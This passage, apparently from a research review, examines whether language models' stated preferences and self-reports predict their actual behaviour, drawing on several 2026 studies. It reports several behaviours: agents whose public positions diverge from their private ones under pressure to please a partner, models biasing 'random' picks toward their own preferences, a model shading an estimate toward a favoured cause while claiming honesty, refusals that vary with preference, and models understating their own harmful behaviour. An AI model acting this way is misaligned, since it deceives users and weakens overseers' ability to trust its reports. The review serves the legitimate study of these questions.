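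If a prompt specifies only a country, it is unclear whose preference the answer describes. A model asked about health in Nigeria could be giving its own view, describing a typical Nigerian or playing a particular one, and it could do one of these when answering the question and another when making the choice.

Answers and choices generally matched less well for African and Asian countries than for North American and European ones. Llama-3.3-70B had an F1 score of 0.51 for the United States and 0.30 for Uganda, and Claude Sonnet 4 had 0.50 for Germany and 0.31 for the Philippines. The gap was much smaller for Gemma-2-9B, which had 0.46 for both the United States and Uganda.

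The scoring could produce such differences even if the models were equally consistent everywhere. This F1 score counts a match only when a model rejects a value in both its answer and its choice. Suppose a model's answers and choices clash on 15 values out of 100 in each of two countries. If it rejects 20 values both times in the first country, it scores 40/(40 + 15), or 0.73. If it rejects only eight both times in the second, it scores 16/(16 + 15), or 0.52. A model that endorses more values when the country is Uganda would look less consistent there for that reason alone.

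The actions may also fit some countries better than others. A language model wrote all 14,784 of them, and people with relevant cultural backgrounds checked a random sample of 90 and judged 88% correct. This suggests that most of the collection is sound, but seven or eight actions per country are too few to show whether those for Uganda are as good as those for the United States.

### Simulated users who care about privacy

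Companies may want to use personas to predict how customers will react to a privacy notice or a security warning. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether this works in *How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes*, turning 15 published studies of people into 30 tests. Four compare answers to questionnaires, 11 compare choices in described situations, and 15 check relationships, such as whether older people have more favourable attitudes to security. Twelve models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.0 Flash, each averaged between 50 and 64 points out of 100.

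These scores measure how closely the simulated population resembles the people in the original studies, not whether a persona that says it guards its privacy then does so. With personas defined only by age, sex, education and income, the questionnaire tests averaged about 66 points and the behaviour tests 56, but the two scores use different formulas. On the behaviour tests, a simulation gets 50 points if the experimental change has no effect on the personas. A larger effect in the right direction gets more points, even if the effect on people was much smaller.

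Two of the ways of writing personas described each persona's attitudes, either to privacy and security in general or to the particular issue in the test. The general descriptions produced the most realistic questionnaire answers, scoring 72 points against 54 for the specific ones. The specific descriptions scored highest on behaviour, with 59 points.

One of the original experiments found that people are more willing to give a website personal information if it links to its privacy policy. Nearly all 100 personas with general attitudes gave false information whether or not the link was there. All 100 personas with specific attitudes gave false information without the link, but only 21 did with it. The personas with specific attitudes did worse on questionnaires. When asked whether they shred or burn personal documents before throwing them away, 754 of 759 chose the top of the scale. With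 general attitudes, 461 did, and many of the personas mentioned obstacles such as not owning a shredder.

A researcher who chose the general descriptions because their survey answers looked realistic would have ended up with personas that ignored the privacy link. To find out whether the answers predict the choices, she would have to compare each persona's answers with its own choices and check whether the personas that claim to be most careful disclose the least.

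She also shouldn't expect perfect agreement, because people don't always act on their concerns. In another of the original experiments, people revealed more sensitive information when they could control which of their answers were published. Personas that always acted on their stated concerns would simulate those people poorly.

Li and colleagues found no benefit from extra reasoning. GPT-5 scored 59 with medium reasoning and 60 with minimal reasoning. This is a reason not to assume that reasoning helps personas predict themselves, though it doesn't refute that suggestion, since resembling people is a different goal.

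### Surveys during a debate

A role often includes a relationship, such as that of an employee who needs her manager's support. In *What LLM Agents Say When No One Is Watching*, Ghaffarizadeh, Mohaddes and colleagues (2026) had two agents running on the same model debate for five rounds whether to promote an employee, endorse a bill or submit a manuscript. The roles gave the agents reasons to take opposite sides.

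On each turn, an agent filled in a 15-item survey and stated its position off the record, after being told that its partner would never see either. It then did both again publicly. Only the public statements became part of the conversation.

In some runs, the prompt gave the first agent a reason to please its partner, such as past sponsorship or a grant application that the partner could influence. Without such a reason, the agent's public and off-the-record positions differed about 3% of the time. With one, they differed 40% of the time on average across ten models, ranging from 9% for Claude Opus 4.6 to over 90% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Agents given a reason were also more sceptical of the proposal in their off-the-record surveys and acknowledged more professional pressure. In the promotion debate, one agent wrote off the record that it had "publicly aligned with the committee" to honour its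 sponsor's influence, although it still found the evidence insufficient.

Ghaffarizadeh and colleagues reject treating the off-the-record answer as the agent's real view. Both answers are text that the model wrote for a described audience. Which answer better predicts behaviour probably depends on who will see the behaviour. The public answer seems the better guide to a vote in an open meeting, and the private answer to a secret ballot. The experiment can't settle this, because nobody voted and the researchers compared the surveys only with each other.

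An agent's public and off-the-record answers can differ little even when pressure to agree has changed both. When Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite expected to need its partner's support in the future, its two answers never differed, but it agreed with its partner in a third of cases, up from about 12% publicly and 11% off the record without that pressure. GPT-5.4 agreed publicly in every case and off the record in a third, up from none. Asking these agents confidentially would therefore not have recovered the positions they took without the pressure.

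### Who gets the blame

In *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?*, Okada, Garg and colleagues (2026) measured choices that had consequences, though only in game points. Their 800 agents, all running on Llama-3.3-70B, looked for food at nine numbered locations. Each location was worth the square of its number, from 1 point to 81, but the chance of losing ten points to a predator also rose with the number. The agents played 120 rounds alone and 60 in pairs. In the paired rounds, each agent chose a location and both ended up at the midpoint, with doubled rewards.

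After every paired round, each agent rated how much of the credit or blame belonged to it. The agents claimed slightly more credit for gains than blame for losses, as people do. People who gave more weight to their partner's preferences when choosing a location showed less of this bias, with a correlation of −0.25. In agents, the correlation was −0.15, and it shrank to −0.04 after adjusting for how far apart the partners' choices were. Okada and colleagues conclude that agents' judgments of responsibility are largely unrelated to how much they compromise, and warn against relying on agents' self-reports to oversee them.

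The warning is reasonable, but this is weak evidence for it. Agents gave the middle rating on 74% of rounds, and ratings that hardly vary can't correlate strongly with anything. After the same adjustment, the human correlation was only −0.13, which was not statistically significantly different from the agents' −0.04. However, a separate regression did find a weaker link in agents than in humans.

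The question didn't match the behaviour closely, either. An agent that blames its partner for a loss hasn't said whether it will move towards that partner's choice next time. The responsibility ratings themselves made sense. Agents took more responsibility when they had chosen a riskier location than their partner, and after a gain this effect was about as large as in people. To test whether agents compromise as much as they say they will, a researcher would have to ask them beforehand how far they will move.

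### Surveys after a day's work

A similar experiment could vary an agent's working conditions and then ask about its attitudes. Suppose one group of agents sorts invoices for a polite manager, and another does the same work for a manager who rejects every batch without explanation. Both groups then rate how fair their employer is. If the second group gives lower ratings, the working conditions changed the survey answers. The agents may be reporting accurately that the manager was unfair, or they may be writing what people would expect a mistreated employee to write.

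The ratings alone don't show whether the second group will work differently. To find out, the researcher could give both groups another batch in which skipping a check saves time and is hard to detect, then count the skipped checks. Only half of each group should fill in the survey first, so that she can tell whether the survey changed the work. If the second group complains more but skips no more checks, the company has learned about its agents' tone. If the second group skips more checks, the company has a practical problem, whether or not those agents complained.

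### Does the role change the preference or only the wording?

If a role changes only how a model talks, the model's survey answers should change, but its choices in tasks the role never mentions should stay the same. Han and colleagues found something close to this pattern when they assigned agreeable personas. Questionnaire scores changed a lot, but how often the model gave in to a user hardly changed.

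In the foraging game, Okada and colleagues gave each agent a role of one or two sentences that described its attitude to risk without mentioning the game. Playing alone, agents told to lean towards the bolder option chose an average location of 7.2, while those told to weigh risk and safety about equally averaged 4.5. The agents replied with only a number, so the roles changed their preference and not just their wording, at least in this one model.

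The roles didn't always change behavior in the way their descriptions implied. A third group of agents were prompted to believe that the best choice has the highest average payoff and to weigh gains and losses evenly, which should have made them neutral about risk. Their average location was 3.1, lower than in either of the other groups, and Okada and colleagues used them as their risk-averse agents. They also earned the least, at 7.7 points per round compared with 12.1 and 14.7. They may have kept to their aim and misjudged the danger, since they had to learn from experience how often the predators attacked. Either way, if a survey had asked these agents what they wanted, they would probably have repeated their prompt, which would have been a poor guide to where they went.

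Roles can also lead agents to follow a mild tendency without exception. In an earlier trial with eight descriptions, one described the agent only as generally preferring to avoid risk and leaning towards the safer option. All 50 agents with that description chose location 1 in every round. A person with that preference would presumably try location 2 at some point.

In a smaller trial, Okada and colleagues found that statements about broad personality traits also changed how much risk agents took, but the range was only about two thirds as wide as with statements about risk. This fits the weak effect of Han and colleagues' agreeable personas, whose descriptions were also broad.

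A role can also change preferences it should leave alone. Ren and colleagues found that a user's attitude to risk influenced the choice of a phone case. Anyone who assigns a role to the payment agent should therefore test the agent on at least two tasks. If the prompt describes the agent as careful with money, one task should test whether it questions a suspicious invoice, and the other whether it still refunds a member who has overpaid.

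## Whether stated preferences influence what agents do in tasks

Suppose a researcher asks the payment agent, without giving it a role, to choose between two customers at a time from a list that includes an animal shelter, a golf club and a law firm. It picks the shelter whenever that is an option, however she words the question, so she can predict that it will do so again. She still doesn't know whether this preference affects anything else the agent does. To find out, she could ask it to check two equally messy sets of invoices, one from the shelter and one from the golf club, without asking which customer it prefers, and count the errors it catches in each.

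A preference can therefore predict further choices of the same kind without influencing the agent's work. If it does influence the work, the agent might try harder for the shelter, give advice that favours it, refuse the golf club's requests more often, or change its strategy, for example by paying the shelter's bills first. Treating both customers equally wouldn't make the survey answer false, because the agent never said it would work harder for the shelter. But the answer wouldn't help predict how the agent treats its customers.

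### Advice, refusals and accuracy

Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested for three of these effects in five frontier models from two companies, identified only as Models A to E. Their paper, *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, comes from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI. The preferences were about 72 entities to which a user might donate money. The published prompts use a placeholder for the type of entity.

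Each model compared all 2,556 pairs of entities five times, and the researchers turned the results into Elo ratings, as Chiu and colleagues did for values. Each model also ranked 36 of the entities in a single reply. The two rankings correlated at 0.91 or 0.92 for every model, so the preferences were consistent across the two formats.

However, the survey asked which entity had "the most positive impact on the world", and the ranking question was similar. A model could answer from what it had learned about each entity without tending to favour any of them in its work.

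Slama and colleagues tested advice with a message in which a user said she had won $1,000 in a lottery and asked which of two entities to give it to. They ran the survey and asked for advice in separate queries. The table shows how the survey ratings correlated with the advice and with the other behaviours they measured. A positive correlation means that the model favoured entities it had rated higher, by recommending them more, refusing less or answering more accurately.

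| Model | Donation advice | Fewer refusals to advise | Accuracy on reading questions | Fewer refusals of reading questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.94 | 0.57 | 0.15 | Never refused |
| B | 0.96 | 0.76 | 0.55 | Never refused |
| C | 0.98 | 0.83 | 0.64 | 0.69 |
| D | 0.98 | 0.66 | −0.24 | −0.54 |
| E | 0.98 | 0.81 | −0.10 | 0.23 |

The correlations for advice are very high, but "Which one should I donate to?" is nearly the same question as "Which one does the most good?" In another test, the user had $100,000 to divide among 36 entities, and the amounts correlated with the survey ratings at 0.80 to 0.91. The instructions were to give more to the more useful entities, which made this test even closer to the survey. These results show that models give advice that matches their judgements, as a user asking for advice would probably want, but not that a preference affects work where nobody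 has asked for the model's opinion.

Refusals are better evidence that stated preferences influence what agents do. Models often declined to choose between two entities, so in the main experiments Slama and colleagues made each reply begin with a statement of compliance and repeated failed queries up to 100 times. They then removed the statement and counted how many attempts each query took. All five models refused more often when they had rated the entities lower, but by very different amounts. When one entity's rating was a standard deviation higher, Model A needed about 0.3 fewer attempts on average and Model D needed 15 to 20 fewer.

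The models' excuses for refusing also varied with preference. When Models C, D and E refused queries about their most preferred quarter of entities, they said that the donation was a personal decision 96% to 99% of the time. For the least preferred quarter, they said this 51% to 61% of the time and claimed more often that they had to stay neutral. Still, the survey ratings may not have caused the refusals, because a controversial entity could both get a low rating and trigger a refusal that the model learned in training.

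Slama and colleagues tested task performance with BoolQ, in which the model reads a passage and answers a yes-or-no question about it. The user told the model that a correct answer would win her $1,000, which she would donate to a named entity. Models B and C were more accurate when the money would go to entities they had rated higher, but the difference was less than one percentage point. Model C's accuracy rose from 88.9% for its least preferred entities to 89.5% for its most preferred, or about 64 more correct answers out of 9,427. Averaging over thousands of questions removes so much noise that even a tiny effect can produce a high correlation, and the correlations here were 0.55 and 0.64.

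The effect is probably real in those two models, because it reappeared on a separate set of 3,270 questions. Model D's negative correlation also reappeared, and was statistically significant only in that set. Slama and colleagues decided before the experiment that an effect in two of the five models would count as weak evidence of a general tendency.

Model D's refusals are also hard to explain as favouritism. It gave donation advice more readily for entities it had rated higher, but refused more reading questions when those entities would benefit. Model C refused more for low-rated entities in both cases. When the prize would go to an entity it had rated low, Model C was also more likely to object that helping would be cheating, although the competition was the same whoever benefited.

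In the last test, agents that could run code and search the web attempted 53 tasks from GAIA, a set of research and reasoning problems for AI assistants, and 16 hacking challenges from Cybench. Slama and colleagues compared how well each model did when the work would benefit one of its five most preferred entities and when it would benefit one of its five least preferred. They ran each combination of task and entity five times. No model did significantly better or worse depending on who would benefit.

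This is reasonable evidence against a large effect, but not against a small one. Each model made 1,325 attempts at GAIA tasks for preferred entities and 1,325 for the others, so chance alone could produce a difference of three or four percentage points. On Cybench, with 400 attempts on each side, chance could produce a difference of about six or seven points. An effect as small as Model C's on the reading test would have gone unnoticed. The prompt also told the agents to solve as many tasks as they could, which might have overridden a mild preference.

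### Offering models what they prefer

In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5, on writing tasks. A model can do a mediocre job on these tasks without getting anything wrong, so they leave more room to try harder than yes-or-no questions do.

They began by asking each model to choose between pairs of outcomes in four domains. Three of the domains involved saving the lives of members of different religions, people from different countries, or animals of different species. The fourth consisted of political policies. Zhou and Ackerman then fitted a Thurstonian model, which assigns each outcome an average utility, u, and allows for some random variation, σ. In its standard form, the probability of choosing outcome i over outcome j is

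P(i over j) = Φ[(uᵢ − uⱼ) / √(σᵢ² + σⱼ²)]

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the utilities are equal, the probability is 50%. If they differ by exactly the amount under the fraction line, it is about 84%.

The researchers set aside 5% of the pairs and used the fitted utilities to predict which option the models chose in each. Mean accuracy was 0.944, and the lowest for any model and domain was 0.889. Some predictions were easy, because a model that prefers saving 1,000 people to saving one is predictable whichever groups they belong to. But accuracy still averaged 0.921 for policies, which didn't involve numbers of lives.

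Next, Zhou and Ackerman offered the outcomes as incentives. Each model wrote essays, abstracts for grant proposals, reports on technical incidents, and translations from Chinese into English. The prompt described a competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's text won. Each comparison used two prompts that were identical except for this outcome, which came from the top third of the model's own ranking in one prompt and the bottom third in the other. For example, GPT-5.4 mini might write one abstract to save 60 giant pandas and another to save a single cockroach.

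Three other models then judged which text was better, without knowing what either would fund. More than half of the 8,400 comparisons were ties. In the rest, the text written for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the time (95% confidence interval 48.7% to 53.6%). None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable advantage for the preferred outcome.

This could simply mean that the judges couldn't recognise better work, so Zhou and Ackerman ran the same kind of comparison with other changes to the prompt:

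- Adding a plea for maximum effort produced the better text 76.8% of the time, with a reliable effect in 25 of the 28 combinations.
- Telling the model that it was "world-class" at the task instead of "skilled" did so 61.2% of the time, with a reliable effect in ten.
- Offering a harmful outcome, compared with mentioning no outcome at all, did so only 40.5% of the time, so the models wrote worse texts when winning would cause harm.

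The models could have written better texts for the outcomes they preferred. Those texts were no better than the ones the models had easily surpassed when urged to make an effort. Larger differences in utility didn't reliably increase the win rate, and letting the models reason before writing an essay made no difference.

The result for harmful outcomes complicates Zhou and Ackerman's conclusion that the preferences don't act as incentives. Those outcomes affected the quality of the models' writing, and the models would presumably rank them near the bottom if asked. But the researchers chose the harmful outcomes separately and left them out of the survey, so it is unclear whether the models were responding to an extreme dislike or had learned in training to avoid helping with anything harmful. Adding these outcomes to the survey would show whether they have much lower utilities than the rest.

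Each prompt also told the model not to mention the sponsor and to focus only on its topic, which may have encouraged it to ignore the incentive. This can't be the whole explanation, since the harmful outcomes had an effect in the same kind of prompt. A small effect of preferred outcomes remains possible, because the upper end of the confidence interval is 53.6%, which is compatible with the tiny differences Slama and colleagues found in two models.

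Zhou and Ackerman suggest that undesirable preferences aren't necessarily a safety concern if they don't motivate a model. This is reassuring about an agent that writes grant proposals, but much less so about one that decides which country gets medical aid. The second agent would be making the kind of choice that the survey predicted with high accuracy, even if the preference didn't affect how well it wrote.

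### Dividing money and playing games

A preference may also fail to carry over when a choice involves several goals or depends on what another player does. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) compared the isolated economic choices of Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B with their choices in games that last one to five rounds.

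In the isolated choices, which economists call elicitation tasks, a model might choose between two ways of dividing money with another person, or between money and a benefit to the environment. Abels and colleagues used 15 sets of these tasks. The tasks are more specific than questionnaires, but they are still vignette choices. The moves in the games are also vignette choices, because the payoffs are imaginary.

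In all three games, the model and a scripted partner each receive ten tokens per round:

- In the Public Goods Game, contributing tokens costs the contributor money but increases the total that the two players earn.
- In the Collective-Risk Dilemma, both players may lose money if they don't contribute enough between them.
- In the Common-Pool Resource dilemma, players draw on a shared resource that can collapse if they take too much.

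Choices in the games also help or harm the environment, by an amount the prompt specifies.

A player who contributes nothing could be selfish, or could have failed to work out the benefits of contributing. Abels and colleagues try to separate these explanations by estimating the player's preferences and its decision errors together. They assume that it values an outcome according to

U = {θₘ[(1 − θₐ)X + θₐY] − θₑ|X − Y| + θₙE} / 10

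Here X is the player's own money, Y is the partner's money and E is the effect on the environment. The weights θₘ, θₑ and θₙ set how much the player values money, equality and the environment, and θₐ is the share of the weight on money that applies to the partner's money. An entirely selfish player has θₐ = 0, and one that values both players' money equally has θₐ = 0.5.

Suppose a player cares only about money and has a θₐ of 0.5. Contributing all ten tokens would cost it five tokens and earn its partner nine. The value of contributing is (0.5 × −5 + 0.5 × 9)/10, or 0.2, so it should contribute. Under the model of decision errors, it can sometimes choose wrongly. The probability of choosing action a is proportional to exp[βQ(a)], where Q(a) is the action's value and a higher β means more consistent choices. If the player could only contribute everything or nothing and β were 10, it would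 contribute 88% of the time.

The model also allows for lapses, in which the player chooses at random. With a lapse rate of 10%, the player in the example would contribute about 84% of the time and otherwise keep everything, even though its preferences never changed. Other parameters represent tendencies to repeat the last move, give less weight to later rounds, or ignore later rounds completely.

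To estimate each model's preferences and errors, Abels and colleagues had it play 500 scenarios per game with different payoffs, 100 of them ten times each. Choices that differ when a model repeats the same scenario suggest errors, while choices that change consistently with the payoffs suggest a preference. The researchers used Bayesian estimation, which gives more weight to combinations of preferences and errors that make the observed choices more likely. They acknowledge that this method doesn't guarantee a unique separation of the two, since different combinations can sometimes explain the same choices.

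In the isolated choices, all three models valued their partner's money about as much as their own, with a θₐ of around 0.5. In every game, θₐ was close to zero. The models also gave less weight to the environment in the games than in the isolated choices.

Poor planning can't fully explain this difference, because in the final round, when there was nothing left to plan for, the models still earned more for themselves than their isolated choices predicted. This was true in all nine combinations of model and game. The preferences estimated from one game did help to predict choices in the others, so the models' behaviour wasn't simply erratic.

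The models may still have had reasons to treat the two settings differently. The game prompts described the rule the partner would follow, and a model might give less weight to the earnings of a scripted player than to those of another person. Some of the isolated choices involved real environmental measures, such as retiring permits to emit carbon dioxide, while the games measured environmental effects in abstract units. The environmental weights are therefore harder to compare across the two settings than the weights on the partner's money.

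Abels and colleagues also gave the models roles with particular priorities. The estimated preferences then matched the instructions fairly well, correlating with the intended weights at 0.83 in the isolated choices and between 0.87 and 0.92 in the games. But the exact weights could be far off. When the role cared only about the environment, the estimated weight on the environment was 0.95 in the isolated choices and 0.99 in the Collective-Risk Dilemma, but only 0.42 in the Common-Pool Resource dilemma. A developer who tested this role only in isolated choices would have expected the model to protect the shared resource more consistently than it did.

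### Preferences that influence actions without being mentioned

*Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) looks for cases where a model's values influence its answer against the user's wishes. This is a stricter test than asking the model for advice, because the user hasn't invited it to apply its own preferences.

In one experiment, models rated how much they liked 100 leisure activities on a scale from 0 to 100. In separate conversations, a user asked each model to settle an argument among friends by picking one of two activities completely at random. If a model followed the instruction, its ratings would be unrelated to how often it picked each activity. Instead, ratings and pick frequency correlated at 0.82 for GPT-5.5 with very high reasoning effort, 0.68 for Claude Opus 4.7, 0.61 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0.46 for Claude Opus 4.8.

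When the models had a tool for flipping a coin, these correlations fell to around zero. Models could also choose at random with a tool that gave the current time, for instance by checking whether the number was odd or even, but they had to decide which number meant which activity. With that tool, the correlation stayed above 0.5 for every model except Claude Opus 4.8. The preferences therefore seem to have influenced choices mainly when the method left the model some freedom.

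The models could also have been protecting the user by steering her away from activities they considered dangerous or bad for her reputation. Betley and colleagues had the models rate how good each activity would be for the user, and these ratings predicted the picks almost as well as the models' own preferences did. When the researchers adjusted for these ratings, the preferences of GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 were still clearly related to their picks. Concern for the user explained Claude Opus 4.8's picks better than its own preferences did.

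Another experiment tested persistence. The user told an agent with a Bitcoin wallet to send a small amount to a particular recipient, but the tool for sending money always returned an error. Betley and colleagues counted how many times the agent tried before giving up, with 50 runs for each recipient. Separately, they asked the model to rate from 0 to 100 how much it would like that recipient to get $10.

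The agents made more attempts, on average, for recipients they had rated higher. The correlation between the rating and the average number of attempts was 0.62 for Claude Opus 4.8, 0.50 for GPT-5.5 and 0.42 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. This is direct evidence that a survey answer can predict effort in a task where the agent acts through a tool call and nobody mentions preferences. However, each model had only about 16 recipients, so the true correlations could be much higher or lower. A 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.2 to 0.85 for Claude Opus 4.8, and would start near zero for GPT-5.5 and below zero for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The researchers call the experiment exploratory.

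The correlations exclude runs in which the agent refused to send the money, so they leave out the strongest objections. All three models refused to pay a charity linked to Hamas. GPT-5.5 refused all 50 requests to pay the Democratic National Committee and 47 of 50 to pay the Trump campaign, but only 16 of 50 to pay the Chinese Communist Party.

Being allowed to choose the recipient also seems to have made Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro more persistent. Both made more attempts when they could choose whom to pay than when the researchers assigned any recipient, including the ones the models chose for themselves. When Gemini 3.1 Pro could choose, 68% of its runs were still going at the 300-turn limit. More attempts aren't necessarily better for the user. In one run, Claude Opus 4.8 tried to pay an animal charity three times, then explained the problem and asked how to proceed. Many users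 would prefer that to another hundred attempts.

Betley and colleagues also found that a model's values influenced its answers in tasks where they inferred those values from its behaviour instead of surveying it. For example, a user asked the model to estimate the number of spots on all living giraffes, and said she would donate to a good cause if the estimate fell on one side of a threshold and to a bad cause if it fell on the other. Claude Opus 4.6 lowered its estimate from 54 million to 36 million, which was on the side that helped the good cause, while repeatedly claiming to give its honest view. This shows that the consequences of an answer can affect it, but not that a survey would have predicted the effect.

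### Why the results differ

| Study | How it measured preferences | Action | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slama and colleagues | Pairwise choices and rankings of entities by their impact on the world | Donation advice, refusals, reading questions and agent tasks | Strong match for advice, moderate to strong for refusals to advise, tiny and mixed effects on accuracy, none found in agent tasks |
| Zhou and Ackerman | Pairwise choices between outcomes | Writing and translation that could win funding for an outcome | Preferences predicted 94.4% of further choices but had no detectable effect on quality |
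| Abels and colleagues | Isolated choices about money and the environment | Moves in three economic games | More selfish play than the isolated choices predicted |
| Betley and colleagues | Ratings of activities and donations | Supposedly random picks and repeated attempts to send money | Correlations of 0.46 to 0.82 for picks without tools and 0.42 to 0.62 for attempts |

Part of the difference comes from how closely the action resembles the survey question. Asking for donation advice is almost the same as asking the survey question, and it produced the strongest match. Sending money to a recipient is also close to saying that one wants the recipient to have it. The connection was much less direct in the writing competition, where the model's text had to win before a sponsor would pay for anything. An agent may act on a preference when its next tool call would satisfy it, but not when the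 benefit depends on a chain of events that the prompt describes in one sentence.

The tasks also gave models different amounts of freedom. A reading question has a correct answer, and a model that knows it has no obvious reason to give another. When a user asks for a random pick, either activity is acceptable, so a slight preference can decide which one the model picks. There is similarly no single correct number of times to retry a failed payment. This difference in freedom would explain why the coin-flipping tool removed the effect of preferences on random picks. It explains the writing results less well, since a model has plenty of freedom in how it writes an essay. Perhaps preferences influence which acceptable option a model chooses more than how well it does a task.

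The choice of models could matter too. Zhou and Ackerman left out the latest frontier models because of their cost, while Betley and colleagues tested large models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Slama and colleagues found that even frontier models differed from each other on the same reading test. They also kept reasoning to a minimum, but more reasoning probably would not have revealed stronger preferences, because it made no difference to the essays and reduced the bias in random picks for Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5.

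Another possible explanation is that the studies measured effort differently. Zhou and Ackerman had judges compare the quality of finished texts, while Betley and colleagues counted attempts. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) measured effort on tedious tasks by how much text a model produced, including its reasoning. In *Motivation in Large Language Models* (2026), a judge rated the effort apparent in each answer, and a separate experiment recorded which of two tasks a model chose. These measures may not agree, since an agent could retry a payment 20 times for a customer it likes but check that customer's invoices no more carefully than anyone else's.

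The sizes of the effects aren't directly comparable either. Model C's correlation of 0.64 on the reading test corresponded to a difference of less than one percentage point, while a 53% win rate in the writing competition might look like no effect. To find out which explanation is right, a researcher could use the same models and recipients in every task. She would ask the payment agent how much it likes each customer, then measure how often it retries a failed refund, how many errors it finds in the customer's invoices, and how well it writes a report that might win the customer a grant. If its ratings predicted only the retries, the studies' results would probably differ because of the tasks rather than the models.

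## Whether the answer is about this particular model

Suppose the payment agent correctly forecasts that it will refund an overpayment in 90 of 100 cases when the member has complained and in 20 of 100 when she hasn't noticed. Those forecasts may still not rely on any information about this particular agent. Its training text includes a great deal about AI assistants and how they respond to complaints, which could be enough to produce those numbers. Similarly, a driver can correctly predict that she will stop at the next red light, but anyone who knows how people drive could have made the same prediction.

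The difference matters when an agent is unusual. Suppose a developer trained this one on records from a firm that corrects unnoticed errors automatically but contests complaints. It now makes refunds in 30 cases out of 100 after a complaint and in 80 out of 100 when nobody has noticed the error. Forecasts based on its own tendencies would be close to these figures, but forecasts based on AI assistants in general would still be 90 and 20. A company that relied on the general forecasts would check the wrong accounts.

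### Three controls

To find out whether a model's answers concern that model in particular, Blandfort and Pawar compared them with three other predictions:

- The generic-agent question. The model answers the same question about "capable AI agents in general". If these answers predict its behaviour as well as its answers about itself do, asking about "you" has added nothing.
- Other models' answers. Other models say what they themselves would do, and the researcher compares their answers with this model's behaviour. If they fit it equally well, the models are probably all describing the same typical assistant.
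- Other models' measured behaviour. The researcher averages how often other models act in each situation and uses that as the forecast, without consulting this model at all. If the forecast is accurate, the models behave alike, so there was little for this one to know about itself in particular.

### Answers and behaviour on nine tests

Five of Blandfort and Pawar's nine tests used only questions and short exchanges. They measured discrimination between applicants, giving in to a user who insists on a wrong answer, choosing a wrong exam answer because it earns more points, lying under pressure and, for comparison, accuracy on knowledge questions. In the other four, the model acted as an agent, and the tests measured whether it would use a forbidden tool, break an airline's policy, hand a customer over to a human, or do serious harm such as blackmail. Six of the twelve entries were small or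 mid-sized models. The other six were Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, each tested with and without reasoning.

In the simplest version of the survey, the model read a description of a situation and said how many times out of 100 it would act. In another version, it saw the exact test items and predicted its own outcome on each. The table gives the average correlation between the answers and the model's behaviour in the held-out situations.

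| Source of the prediction | Situation described | Exact items shown |
|---|---|---|
| The model's answers about itself | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| Its answers about AI agents in general | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Average of other models' answers about themselves | 0.10 | 0.35 |

Other models' measured behaviour was the best predictor, at 0.53. A survey can be useful even with a lower score, because predicting from other models' behaviour requires running them through the same tests.

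Showing the items clearly improved answers about the model itself, but it improved the generic answers too. With the items shown, answers about the model did 0.03 worse than the generic ones (95% confidence interval from 0.10 worse to 0.03 better), so any advantage from asking about "you" is probably tiny.

Other models' answers had an unfair advantage because they were averaged, which cancels out some of their errors. Blandfort and Pawar also compared models one at a time. With the items shown, a model's answers about itself correlated at 0.27 with its own behaviour and at 0.25 with another model's. If the answers contained much self-knowledge, the first figure should be well above the second.

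A model asked about AI agents in general might still picture itself, especially since the descriptions addressed it as "you" before the final question. When Blandfort and Pawar rewrote the descriptions in the third person and tried them with the six smaller models on the development situations, the self and generic questions still did about equally well, at 0.07 and 0.06 without the items and 0.37 and 0.38 with them. If a model pictured itself, its answers should also fit its own behaviour better than other models' behaviour, but they fit it barely any better.

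With the items shown, a model's forecasts for itself and for AI agents in general correlated at only 0.43 across situations. Blandfort and Pawar tested whether the differences between the two forecasts reflected self-knowledge. If they did, a payment agent that says 70 for itself and 50 for agents in general should make more refunds than other agents in that situation. They compared each difference with how far the model's actual rate was from the other models' average. In four versions of the comparison, the correlations were between −0.03 and 0.05, and none was distinguishable from zero. This is the most direct evidence in their study that asking about "you" changes the answer without making it more specific to the model.

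### How much there was to know

A failure to find self-knowledge means little on tests where all models behave alike. Blandfort and Pawar estimated how much of the behaviour was specific to each model with

model-specific share = 1 − (r/c)²

where r is the correlation between the model's rates and the other models' average, and c is the noise ceiling, the highest correlation that measurement noise allows. If r is 0.72 and c is 0.90, their ratio is 0.8 and the share is 36%.

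The share was only about 4% for knowledge questions, because models tend to find the same subjects hard, and about 10% for the exam test. It was about 97% for breaking the airline's policy, so most of the variation there was specific to each model. Even when the models were shown the items, their answers about themselves correlated with their violations at only 0.11. This is weak evidence that models can't predict their own violations, because the test had just seven held-out situations and the models saw only the opening of what became a long conversation.

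After adjusting for other models' behaviour, item-by-item answers also correlated slightly with the model's own behaviour (0.12, 95% confidence interval 0.05 to 0.20), mainly because of the discrimination test and the test in which users insist on wrong answers. This could reflect self-knowledge, or general knowledge about AI assistants that the other models' average did not capture.

Giving models their own record didn't reveal any special insight either. When a model was given its measured rates in other situations, its forecasts correlated with its behaviour at 0.19. A separate model, Claude Sonnet 4, reached 0.28 with the same record. On the development situations, six models were given their own and each other's records, and their forecasts were about equally good with their own (0.24) and another model's (0.25).

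### The flattering shift

Asking about "you" more clearly changed how high or low the answers were. On the six tests where a high rate is harmful, models' forecasts for themselves were on average 15 percentage points lower than their forecasts for AI agents in general, or 9 points lower when the models were shown the items. On knowledge questions, where a high rate is good, their forecasts for themselves were 7 points higher. A general tendency to give low numbers would not explain both results. Blandfort and Pawar added this comparison after seeing the held-out results, so it is exploratory. They had, however, correctly predicted that models would understate their behaviour.

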